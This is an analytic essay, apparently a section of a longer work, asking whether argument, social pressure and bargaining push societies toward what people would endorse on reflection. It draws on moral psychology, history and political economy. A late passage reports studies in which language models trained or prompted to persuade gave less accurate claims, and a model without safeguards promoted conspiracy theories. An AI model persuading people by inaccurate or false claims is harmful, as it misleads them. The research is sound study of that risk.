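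Alexander thought that, in ideal conditions, logical debate favours the side that is right, because that side can present stronger evidence, cite more experts and appeal to more compelling moral principles. Two people who disagree must choose to talk to each other, stick to an agreed subject, respect each other and admit that they might be wrong, with no audience keeping score. By that standard, he thought, the United States had almost no debate during the 2016 election. The nearest thing he saw regularly was cognitive psychotherapy. A patient who believes that everyone hates her might agree to predict whether her boyfriend will say he does, and then ask him. Even then, she usually takes months to start doubting the belief.

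A side that is wrong may agree to such a procedure because it doesn't know that it is wrong. In Alexander's parable, a patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and that his psychiatrist is the patient. Both agree to take the same drug, since each expects it to cure the other. Harold and Ruth, the headmaster and the mother who disagreed about caning, could agree to a trial of detention for the same reason.

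Alexander also had some evidence that facts are not useless. The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler had reported that correcting people's misconceptions could strengthen them, while Porter and Wood found the opposite. The four then designed a larger study together and found that corrections usually did not backfire. That is encouraging about factual beliefs, although a correction that does not backfire may still change very little.

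He described truth as a weak signal and hoped that the errors of many observers would cancel out. Errors cancel out only if they are independent. In 1650, a thousand magistrates who had all learned as children that witches exist would have made the same mistake, and averaging their opinions would have preserved it.

### Mill on truth and persecution

John Stuart Mill had a less demanding account of truth's advantage. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people can stamp out a true opinion many times, but that over the ages others will generally rediscover it, until it reappears when conditions are favourable and gains enough followers to survive later attacks. He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood. The Reformation, he wrote, broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He did not think people were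 more zealous for truth than for error, and he expected sufficiently heavy legal or social penalties to stop either from spreading.

Suppose, for illustration, that any persecuted opinion has a 5 per cent chance of surviving each time it appears. An opinion that appears only once will probably vanish, but one that people independently rediscover twenty times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, chance of surviving at least once. After sixty appearances the chance is 95 per cent. Repeated rediscovery can have this effect even if nobody debates well, so it is a plausible source of a pull that shows only over centuries.

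But people reinvent errors as well as truths. They have accused unpopular minorities of poisoning wells in many times and places. A true opinion has the advantage only if something outside people's heads keeps prompting it, as the night sky does for astronomers. The closest equivalent in morals is probably the harm a practice does, which continues for as long as the practice does. A sailor can object to flogging without having read earlier arguments against it. But this favours only objections that somebody can notice and express.

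### From what is true to what people would want

Mill and Alexander were mainly concerned with whether true opinions win, whereas the forum claim is about whether conflict moves toward what the participants would want on reflection.

When a dispute rests on a factual mistake, argument that favours the better-supported side also moves people toward what they would want on reflection. If debate teaches Harold that caning does not keep order, it moves his decision closer to what he would want on reflection, more or less by definition.

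But true statements can lead people away from what they would want on reflection. Alexander's essay mentions that tobacco companies sponsored accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking, to draw people's attention to those causes instead. A smoker who read only this research would have learned nothing false, but he might have been more likely to keep smoking against his own considered wishes. So argument has to favour the true statements that matter to the decision, in roughly the right proportions.

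Disagreements about values are harder, because no study could check a belief like Ruth's that no adult should hit a child. If there are independent moral truths, debate might lead people to truths that some of them would not want to live by, however long they thought about it. If there are no such truths, debate can favour a moral view only by appealing to what listeners already care about. The second case fits the reflective standard better, because people who change their minds for the sake of their own concerns can endorse their new view. Still, a listener may find a principle compelling mainly because it is convenient.

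The gap between what is true and what people would want on reflection would be small if most moral disputes depended on facts and people acted on the facts once they accepted them. The people affected by a practice would also have to be able to contribute what they know. For example, two headmasters debating caning could be honest and otherwise well informed but not know what it is like to be a frightened pupil.

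### Good customs that lose the argument

Alexander later raised a problem with his own view in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). Reasoning can destroy customs that work, because the people who follow them often can't explain why they work. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose work Alexander had been discussing, describes communities in the Amazon that spend days scraping, washing and resting bitter manioc, which removes cyanide. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide can do serious damage over years. A sceptic who proposed skipping the extra work would have had the better argument, because the defenders could only have appealed to tradition.

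This objection is serious for debate among people who know too little, but weaker against the standard of endorsement on reflection. Anyone who learned about cyanide would want to keep the custom, and could understand why within a minute. But debate favours reasons that people can state now, while reflection under this standard includes facts that people may not discover for centuries.

A reformer can reduce the danger by trying a change in a few places first and waiting for slow effects to appear. The example also gives no general reason to trust old customs. The people who suffer from manioc poisoning also decide how to cook it, so a community has some chance of settling on a safe method. But a custom that lets husbands control their wives' property may last just as long because it suits the husbands.

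### Money, confidence and stubborn minorities

LessWrong's reference page *Asymmetric Weapons* includes Davis Kingsley's warning that a means of winning can also favour the wrong side. Violence favours the strong, shouting favours the loud and television advertising favours people with money. A town that settles its school policy through long evening meetings favours residents with free evenings. If it ignores anyone who gets upset, it favours those who have less to be upset about. People also try to move a dispute to where they are strongest, usually without thinking of themselves as enemies of truth.

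Kingsley's point applies to debate as well, since educated and articulate people are better at it. Some of these advantages will fall on different sides in different disputes and cancel out over time. But wealth and education tend to go together, and people who have both share some interests, so their advantage is unlikely to cancel out in disputes about property or labour.

Certainty is a more direct threat. If it makes people more willing to coerce others, as the forum thread suggested, then coercion favours those who have thought too little to have doubts.

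In one experiment, stubbornness alone was enough to change a group's convention. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, pairs of participants saw a photograph of a face and each typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched. After a group had settled on one name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. The old name survived when these committed members were well below a quarter of the group, but at around a quarter they could overturn it. No name was better than another, so the new name did not succeed on its merits.

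Suppose 60 per cent of a town would support a reform on reflection, but only a third of them, or 20 per cent of the town, are certain enough to insist on it. If three-quarters of the remaining 40 per cent are equally certain in opposing it, committed opponents make up 30 per cent of the town. If a view needs committed support from a quarter of the town to prevail, only the minority view has enough.

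The experiment makes this look easier than it is. Participants only wanted to match their partners, and they lost nothing by giving up a name. People defending their religion or their income would resist for longer, and real disputes usually have stubborn people on both sides. Certainty also doesn't always come from a lack of thought. A pupil may be quite sure that caning is wrong because he knows how much it hurts. The objection succeeds when people are certain mostly because they haven't considered the other side, and nobody has shown how common that is.

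### A tilt in American opinion

If argument favours the better-supported side of a moral dispute, that side should gain support over time. Researchers in Sweden have tested this with American surveys. They start from the finding that liberals and conservatives both care about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity matter mainly to conservatives. The position that is easier to defend with arguments both groups accept should therefore gain support, and gain it faster the larger its advantage in those arguments.

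In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) measure the advantage by asking people a moral question and giving them a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". People tick the arguments that support their own answer and those they expect their opponents to use. If somebody thinks that arguments from harm and fairness support a ban on caning, and that an argument from liberty supports keeping caning, the ban scores 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers average these scores across respondents. A related study, *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022), found a correlation of 0.92 between liberals' and conservatives' scores. People evidently recognise which arguments favour a position even when they reject that position.

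The group's main result, from 2019, covers 74 moral issues and 44 years of surveys. Jansson and Strimling (2025) report in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* that one side's advantage in arguments about care and fairness explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed. Other kinds of argument explained little. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling gives the example of same-sex marriage. The case for it rests on fairness and the case against it on authority and purity, so opinion moved quickly. On euthanasia and a ban on pornography, both sides have powerful arguments and opinion moves more slowly.

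Strimling and colleagues also checked whether the method could have predicted 63 opinions in 2018 from survey data up to 2010. Forecasts that used the argument scores had a root mean squared error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. Over two years, forecasts using the scores did no better than those extending past trends. But the researchers collected the scores after much of the change had taken place, so people may find a fairness argument for gay rights obvious partly because they have heard the winning side make it for years. To guard against fitting the theory to known results, the researchers also published predictions for 102 opinions before the 2020 survey data came out.

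An experiment gives more direct evidence that the arguments themselves can change minds. Jansson and Strimling asked 375 people about nine issues before and after showing them short arguments about care and fairness, short arguments about authority, loyalty and purity, or no argument. The arguments about care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while the others moved only conservatives. The arguments did not all support liberal positions. Participants read, for example, that the military protects human rights abroad and that banning pornography would protect women from abuse. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling describes the result as a built-in tilt.

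So some arguments have a wider reach than others, but none of this work measures whether the arguments are sound. The work assumes, as *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* states, that people are swayed only by arguments they value. Norms can also change without anyone learning anything new. In the process that *Global directions of change in moral norms* describes, the arguments stay the same, and norms change because people keep exposing one another to them.

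Wide reach might still be a rough guide to what both sides would want on reflection. A conservative who comes to accept same-sex marriage because she thinks discrimination is unfair has applied a value she already held. She changed her mind after a short explanation, which is what weak extrapolation requires.

However, the theory's explanation of why conservatives move gives less support to the idea that argument favours the better-supported side. In Eriksson and colleagues' computer model, conservatives who talk only to each other do not shift on average, because they respond equally to every kind of argument. They shift because they sometimes talk to liberals, who have already moved and now argue for their new position. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, in an abstract in *Trends in public opinion*, attribute this to liberals' "refusal to be influenced by certain kinds of arguments".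 If conservatives had heard a balanced set of arguments and weighed them by all their own values, they might not have moved, and liberals who thought harder about loyalty might have moved toward them.

Survey data fit this picture. In two surveys, of 4,395 and 17,653 people, Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold liberal moral opinions, while among conservatives the frequency of discussion made little difference. This pattern may also arise because liberals with strong opinions enjoy discussing them. The tilt requires open discussion, and Strimling told Nautilus that effective arguments are not enough unless people are discussing the question.

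The Swedish research is therefore good evidence that argument moves opinion more toward one side than the other, at least in the recent United States, but weaker evidence that it moves opinion toward what both sides would want if they thought more. The imbalance comes partly from values the two sides share and partly from one side's greater resistance to the other's arguments.

### Students who read about meat

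In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether moral arguments affect what people do. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video on the topic, and joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity.

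The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 per cent. A separate measure of food choices, using meal vouchers, detected no effect, but few students used the vouchers. In a follow-up, the researchers also showed half the students footage from factory farms. Students again bought less meat, and the film made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that argument is more effective than documentaries.

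These results show that a moral argument can influence ordinary behaviour, at least for a while. They do not show that a good argument has more influence than a bad one, because no group studied a case for eating meat. To test that, researchers could have equally skilled teachers defend opposite conclusions, then check which students still agreed after hearing both.

### The dispute over moral reasoning

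Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, use the meat experiment to support a broader case that reasoning helps to cause moral progress. They begin with Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, known for picketing military funerals with hateful signs. She left in 2012 after friendly opponents on Twitter pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has observed that the arguments against duelling, slavery and footbinding were familiar long before those practices ended. Kumar and May reply that a moral argument is like an avocado tree, which can take many years to bear fruit. They may be right, but if an argument can take any length of time to work, it is hard to find a case that would count against their theory.

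Kumar and May also use "reasoning" broadly, to include applying principles, treating like cases alike, and taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what to do, which they call social proof. For example, hotel guests reused their towels more often when a sign told them that most guests did so. But a sign saying that most guests asked for fresh towels would presumably have had the opposite effect. Social proof helps whichever practice is already common or spreading, so it is a symmetric means even if it is a rational one. Kumar and May accept that it can preserve the status quo.

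Treating like cases alike is more promising, although it does not settle which judgement should change. Somebody who notices that pigs are as intelligent as dogs could stop eating pork or stop worrying about cruelty to dogs. People tend to give up whichever judgement they hold less firmly, so the result depends on their stronger convictions, which is close to what endorsement on reflection means. If those convictions are prejudices, people who make their judgements consistent will apply the prejudices to more cases.

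Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Their main target is a 2022 book by Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, but several of their criticisms also apply to Kumar and May. Both works rely on experiments about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Participants who first consider pushing a man into its path, which most condemn, become more critical of diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. Kumar and his co-authors see this as people treating like cases alike. Rehren and Blunden reply that psychologists have other explanations for the shift, and that in one of the main studies it was only half a point on a seven-point scale. Going from accepting slavery to rejecting it requires a much larger change.

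Small shifts could add up if people reasoned about an issue often and each shift lasted. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that follows the same people for long enough to find out. One review covered experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection, and most of them found no significant effect on moral judgement. Almost 80 per cent of the published studies in the review used dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, which may reveal little about how people come to treat outsiders as equals.

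Historical cases also leave it unclear whether learning the facts made people more tolerant. If 30 people in a town of 100 learn accurate facts about a minority, and a different 30 give up their prejudice against it, the town becomes better informed and more tolerant, but no one has reasoned from the facts to tolerance. Tolerance may also come first, with people losing their prejudice and then making friends in the minority and learning about them. Or rising incomes may produce both changes. Research on contact between groups suggests that it reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and that gaining knowledge matters less.

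These criticisms apply strongly to Kumar and May's account of gay rights. They cite a 33 per cent fall in anti-gay bias over a decade and suggest that many people reasoned from a gay friend or relative to gay people in general. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't measure how people reasoned. The meat experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided who studied which topic, though a likeable teaching assistant may have influenced the students as much as the argument did.

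Rehren and Blunden limit their case to reasoning as a direct cause, where large numbers of people reason their way to new beliefs. They set aside the possibility that argument persuades a few people, whose views then spread through prestige, law and social pressure. The forum claim could be true through this indirect route even if most people never change a moral belief by reasoning, as long as the small groups that start moral changes choose their causes a little better than chance. The forum commenter suspected that such groups often choose for poor reasons, and neither paper tests whether they do.

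### Persuasion by AI

A worry in the forum exchange was that AI-assisted persuasion might favour bad ideas. AI systems also make it easier to test whether argument works equally well for either side, because researchers can have the same skilled persuader defend opposite conclusions.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People were responding to what looked like evidence and had little opportunity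 to check it.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues compared truth and falsehood more directly in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which was told to argue either for the theory or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version produced similar results. Like Alexander's documentaries, argument in these conversations worked about equally well for either side.

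Two further results were more encouraging. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information gave the truth an advantage by greatly reducing the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories. These results suggest that which side argument favours depends heavily on whether listeners hear a reply and whether anyone enforces accuracy. But an accuracy rule would not stop a persuader from choosing only the convenient facts, as the tobacco companies did when they paid for sound research into possible causes of disease other than smoking.

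## How neglected interests push back

People who suffer under an arrangement can create pressure to change it without winning an argument about it. Pupils who hate the cane can play truant, and their parents can withhold the school's fees, until the headmaster has a reason to change his rules whatever he thinks of their case. Such pressure could move a society toward what its members would want on reflection, even if nobody is persuaded, as long as bad arrangements provoke more of it than good ones.

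### From discontent to unrest

Railton used an ideal adviser to define a person's good. He then defined an arrangement as morally right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He called this social rationality. In this informed sense, a group can have an interest that none of its members yet feels.

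He then described a mechanism that pushes societies in this direction. Someone who neglects one of his own interests, such as sleep, usually feels worse and eventually changes his habits. Similarly, an arrangement that gives little weight to a group's interests can cause dissatisfaction and unrest. When unrest breaks out, the group and its allies press for those interests to get more weight in public decisions and in the norms that people teach one another. This pressure brings the arrangement closer to counting everyone's interests.

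This pushback can start even when nobody believes the society is unjust. Railton imagined a society that all its members think just, including those it treats badly. Morale may still fall and people may obey officials less readily, and this malaise later helps to explain why some members come to think the society unjust. He also noted, from the work of social historians, that long-suffering groups often rebel only when somebody takes away a customary right. Their rebellion helps to bring about something new, even though they only want the old right back.

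The discontent can stay hidden for generations. Upbringing and narrow experience may keep people from wanting what would be good for them. They may also be too scattered to organise, or too frightened of the police. Railton expected unrest when people gain experience that brings their wants closer to their interests, when repression weakens, when they find new resources or ways to organise, or when they stop believing that change is impossible. Five hundred mill-hands who work together every day have more of these advantages than a maid who works alone in a private house.

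Arrangements that neglect people's interests leave more people discontented than considerate ones do. A ruler who neglects his subjects has to pay for guards every year, and a bad harvest or a lost war could always bring down his regime. Suppose that upheavals end 10 per cent of neglectful arrangements each decade but only 5 per cent of considerate ones, and that each upheaval is equally likely to lead to either kind. In the long run, the society will spend two-thirds of its time under considerate arrangements, because they last twice as long on average.

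Railton claimed only that in the long run, if outside events did not interfere, one could expect an uneven trend toward including the interests of groups "capable of some degree of mobilization". In other circumstances he expected the opposite, and he pointed out that plantation slavery in the Americas began late in world history and lasted for hundreds of years. He also thought that societies learn less reliably than individuals do, because the people who make a harmful choice may not be the ones it harms. A landlord who raises the rent doesn't go hungry as a result, whereas a man who stays up too late is tired the next day.

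Railton named three historical patterns that seemed to fit his account. People have extended moral standing from the tribe to the nation and, at least in theory, to the whole species. They have come to justify moral rules by their effects on human beings instead of by divine command or codes of honour. And some rules have developed earlier and more securely than others. Nearly everyone can rob or attack somebody and nearly everyone fears it, so rules against theft, violence and broken promises are old and stable. Where one group can hurt another with little risk to itself, as under slavery, caste or the subordination of women, Railton expected improvement to come late and be fragile. He saw the same contrast between countries, which accept a ban on aggression more readily than a duty to share their wealth.

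Railton knew the history before he described the patterns, and he called his account sketchy and one-sided. His most useful observation is that rules develop unevenly, because it shows where the mechanism should fail. But a cynic would expect the same unevenness. If people simply get whatever they have the power to demand, rules will protect those who can retaliate, and social rationality isn't needed to explain the pattern.

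### Kant's quarrelsome citizens

The idea that conflict drives people toward an order none of them planned is much older. Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), wrote of the "unsocial sociability" of human beings, who seek one another's company but want everything their own way. Each expects the others to resist him, and the rivalry makes him overcome his laziness. Without it, Kant thought, people would live as peacefully as the sheep they herd and never develop their talents. He compared citizens to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to reach past its neighbours for light, while a tree on its own grows crooked.

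Kant thought states would learn in the same way. Wars, the cost of armaments and finally exhaustion would drive them into a league with common laws, which is what "reason could have told them at the beginning". This is close to the forum commenter's claim, since on his account people who fight long enough end up, after terrible suffering, roughly where reflection would have taken them. Kant also described a milder pressure. A state that restricts its citizens' freedom damages its trade and loses power to its rivals, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to leave them free.

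Kant was confident of progress because he believed that nature intends every creature's capacities to develop fully, a premise few people now share. He admitted that experience revealed very little of the path he described, and he considered the possibility that discord would eventually destroy civilisation. Railton's version assumes no purpose in nature. It requires only that people react when others ignore their interests, so it does not guarantee where they will end up.

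### Toleration as a last resort

Religious toleration in Europe is the classic case of a settlement that hardly anyone had fought for. In the sixteenth century, most Catholics and most Protestants wanted their own church to be the only one in their country, and many believed that a country with two churches would fall apart. The French fought eight civil wars over religion between 1562 and 1598, and the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed millions in central Europe. The Edict of Nantes ended the French wars by giving Protestants limited rights, and the Peace of Westphalia gave some protection to religious minorities in the German lands. The historian Herbert Butterfield regarded toleration as a last resort for people who still hated each other but could not go on fighting.

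A small calculation shows how this can happen without any change in values. Suppose each side values ruling the country alone at 10, sharing it at 4 and living under the other church at 0. Before the war, each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and expects the fighting to do it 1 unit of harm. War then looks worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to each side, which is more than 4, so neither will share. At least one side must be wrong, because the two chances add up to 140 per cent. Suppose both sides learn from thirty years of fighting that the chance is 50 per cent and the harm is 4. War is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, so both prefer to share.

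Both sides have learned something about their own strength that a well-informed adviser could have told them before the first battle. A truce can therefore be what they would want under weak extrapolation, even if both detest it.

Such a truce is only as stable as the balance of power. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent and its losses from fighting fall to 2, war is worth 7 to it, and that side will break the agreement. Something similar happened in France, where the crown took away the Protestants' military strongholds in 1629 and Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685.

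John Rawls called a truce of this kind a *modus vivendi*. He contrasted it with a consensus in which each side supports the settlement for its own moral reasons and would keep to it even if that side became strong enough to win. He thought the truce could grow into the consensus over time, as people saw that it worked, began to trust opponents who kept their word, and reinterpreted the doctrines that had seemed to forbid it. In the example, they might come to value ruling alone at only 3, so that even certain victory would be worth less to them than sharing.

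Some of that growth probably came from learning. A magistrate sure that two churches would ruin a country could look at Dutch towns that prospered with several. But people also grew up under the new rules, and children can learn to approve of a bad settlement as easily as a good one. The descendants of the soldiers of 1572 believed in toleration, but that is weak evidence that the soldiers themselves would have accepted it as a principle after an evening's explanation. It is much more plausible that they would have accepted the truce.

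### Votes as insurance against revolution

Economists have tried to measure this kind of pressure in the history of voting rights. In the nineteenth century, rich men in several European countries gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that the rich did so because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises.

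Invented figures can illustrate their model. A poor family gets 10 a year if the rich share nothing and 14 if they share. After a revolution, which would destroy part of the country's wealth, the family would get 12. The rich share only in years when the poor are organised enough to revolt. If that happens one year in ten, the family can expect an average of 10.4 in future years, so a generous gift this year will not stop it from revolting while it can. Giving the poor the vote prevents the revolt, because they can then set taxes themselves and the family gets 14 every year.

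Surprisingly, the rich can keep power without extending the vote when the poor are stronger. If the poor can threaten revolution in seven years out of ten, and the rich share whenever the threat returns, the poor can expect an average of 12.8 without the vote, which is better than a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might explain why Germany, whose socialist party was the most developed in Europe, created a welfare state without giving workers real political power, while Britain and France extended the vote.

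Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, was open about his motive, telling Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The resulting act of 1832 left Britain with 813,000 voters and about 23 million people without a vote. In the 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but most of the House of Commons saw no need. A sharp economic downturn followed, and in 1866 there were riots in Hyde Park. The following year Parliament passed a reform that increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The case for reform had presumably not become much better since the 1850s, but refusing it had become more dangerous. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927, and governments spent more on educating the poor.

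Speeches are weak evidence of motive, since a minister who wants reform for other reasons may still use the danger of revolution to frighten his colleagues into supporting it. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, instead measured fear using revolutionary events across Europe, reasoning that a revolution in one country alarms neighbouring governments and encourages their opponents. They compared these events with changes in voting law between 1820 and 1938. Each additional event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform. If the chance of reform in a given year was 5 per cent, that would raise it to about 8 per cent.

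The link remained when Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, war, inequality and other possible causes. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to be at least 2.5 times as important as the measured ones to explain it. In Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, the link is stronger between countries that were close in distance or language. But pamphlets also travel most easily between such countries, so persuasion may account for part of the effect.

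In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016) found that Russia's reforms of the 1860s gave peasants less representation in districts where there had been more unrest. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction about frequent threats, although the way governments later redistributed resources did not fit their theory. The finding about representation is a difficulty for Railton, because peasants got less formal say where they had pushed harder.

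*Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical study of countries around the world, attributes votes for the poorer classes to the threat of revolution but votes for women to electoral calculation. Once several parties were competing, some expected to gain from women's support. A group that threatens no one may therefore still gain influence if rivals have a reason to court it.

In the British case, the reformers and the reformed agreed on little beyond wanting to avoid a revolution. Most of the elite would have preferred to keep both peace and power. More people's interests counted than before, as Railton predicted, but the outcome looks more like the truce in the wars of religion than like a shared moral conclusion.

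### Crowds without weapons

Strikes, boycotts and mass protests are a better candidate for an asymmetric means than armed force, because they usually need large numbers of people, while a small army can win. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared more than 300 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, as did about 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attributed much of the difference to nonviolent campaigns drawing more people. Parents can stay away from work and pensioners can stand in a square, though few of them would join a guerrilla band, and soldiers hesitate to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives.

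These figures may overstate how well nonviolence works. Organisers might choose peaceful methods mostly where the government is already weak or the cause already popular, in which case those circumstances would explain part of the success. The success rate has also fallen. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, with fewer than one in ten succeeding. But governments had learned how to wait out or divide protest movements, and they may get better at it.

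The need for numbers favours some causes over others. A few landowners who want to keep their privileges can hire soldiers, but they will struggle to gather a large crowd. However, a popular cause is not always one that people would support on reflection, and a majority can strike against a minority. In 1974, Protestant workers in Northern Ireland held a general strike against a new government in which Catholics shared power. Paramilitaries intimidated people into joining, but the strike also had wide support, and the government fell within two weeks.

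Crowds express what people want now, including what they want by mistake. They are a better guide to what people would want on reflection when the participants have lived under the disputed practice. For example, the black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who boycotted the city's buses in 1955 already knew what segregated seating was like.

### Counting power instead of people

Railton's standard counts everyone's interests equally, but pressure counts them according to power. A simple bargain shows how large the difference can be. Suppose two groups have to divide £100 million of public money. Each values every pound equally, and both get nothing if the talks fail. In a standard model of bargaining, which extends one by the mathematician John Nash, they choose the division that maximises

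xᵖ(100 − x)¹⁻ᵖ,

where x is the first group's share in millions and p is its fraction of the bargaining power. The maximum comes where p/x = (1 − p)/(100 − x), which gives x = 100p. Each group's share of the money equals its share of the power.

If £100 million is divided according to power, a group with 20 per cent of the people and 5 per cent of the power gets £5 million, whereas counting everyone equally would give it £20 million. Each of its members gets about a fifth of what each person in the other group receives. Better information would not help, because neither side has made a mistake. Both prefer any division to no deal, so on reflection both would want a deal, but their relative power would still determine its terms.

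In some disputes, one group can gain without another losing as much. Two churches can both practise their faith in the same country, and a weak group may get most of what it needs when this requires little sacrifice from others. That is why Railton expected early agreement where people's interests are compatible. Groups can also use their gains to become more powerful, which made the vote so valuable. If the smaller group spends its £5 million on schools and newspapers and doubles its power, it will get £10 million next time, although the other group has £95 million to spend on keeping its advantage.

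The harder cases are groups with almost no power. If p is zero, so is the group's share. People who have not been born and six-year-olds cannot strike, and a strike by a very small minority may go unnoticed. A badly kept hen may lay fewer eggs, which gives the farmer a reason to keep her healthy but no reason to care about her beyond that. If conflict moves societies toward anything, it moves them toward what the powerful would want on reflection, with everyone else's wants counted only as far as they can make trouble.

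### Allies

The usual reply is that allies can act for those who cannot push back themselves. Railton recognised that children and future generations are a special problem for his mechanism, and he thought the solution lay in how people come to include others in their own interests. People look after their future selves in much the same way, even though those future selves cannot put any pressure on them.

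Suppose that allies of a powerless group hold 10 per cent of the power in the bargain and spend half of what they win on the group. The group then gets £5 million. Mild sympathy spread across the whole population would do less. If everyone valued a pound for the group half as much as a pound for themselves, they would all keep their money and the group would get nothing. But real people give up their first few pounds more easily than their last, so widespread sympathy can still help the group when the cost is low.

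If people become allies of a group by identifying with it, children should do better than farm animals, since every adult was once a child. History roughly fits this prediction. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 stopped most textile mills from employing children under nine, who had no votes or unions. The campaign was partly self-interested, because many adult mill-workers hoped that shorter hours for children would mean shorter hours for everyone. Parliament had already outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, but allies have protected animals mostly where doing so required little sacrifice. People who would report a neighbour for beating a dog still pay for the slaughter of tens of billions of farm animals a year.

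Allies also have to guess what the group wants, and the group may have no way to correct them. Officials who took Indigenous children from their families in Canada and Australia often believed they were helping the children. When weaker people can push back, their protests give well-meaning allies information they may lack.

When groups without power rely on allies, someone first has to turn bystanders into allies. A class on the ethics of meat did this, very slightly, for the students who then bought less meat. So for these groups, the mechanism that was supposed to work without argument needs argument or sympathy to get started.

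### When rulers no longer need people

Poor people have usually been able to refuse to do work that others need, a source of power that future generations lack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove this power. They think governments and economies serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People control these systems deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. They consider the second reason easier to overlook.

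Kant's point about trade extends to almost everything a state does, because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they need most people to obey the law willingly. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and motivated armies encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising the people who staff his police.

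If AI systems did most of the work, the state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to invest in its citizens. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with autonomous weapons would not need their consent, and better surveillance might allow it to stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue while politicians let machines draft and interpret more and more of the laws. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, because governments and companies that kept people in charge would risk falling behind those that did not.

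In the bargaining model, the change gives rulers a better alternative to an agreement. Suppose citizens and rulers have equal bargaining power and are dividing £100 million. If both get nothing when talks fail, the citizens receive £50 million. If the rulers can keep £90 million without the citizens' cooperation, only £10 million depends on a deal, and the citizens get half of that, or £5 million, even though there are as many of them as before and they bargain just as well.

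The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their incentive to do so, draws the same comparison. It exaggerates in describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudis and Omanis are much better off, though they have little say in how their rulers govern. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably while losing influence.

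Norway is a more hopeful example. It was already a democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Established institutions can evidently survive large revenues that don't come from citizens' work. But Norway still needs its citizens as teachers, nurses, police officers and oil workers. No country has yet tested whether democracy would survive if the government needed its citizens for almost nothing.

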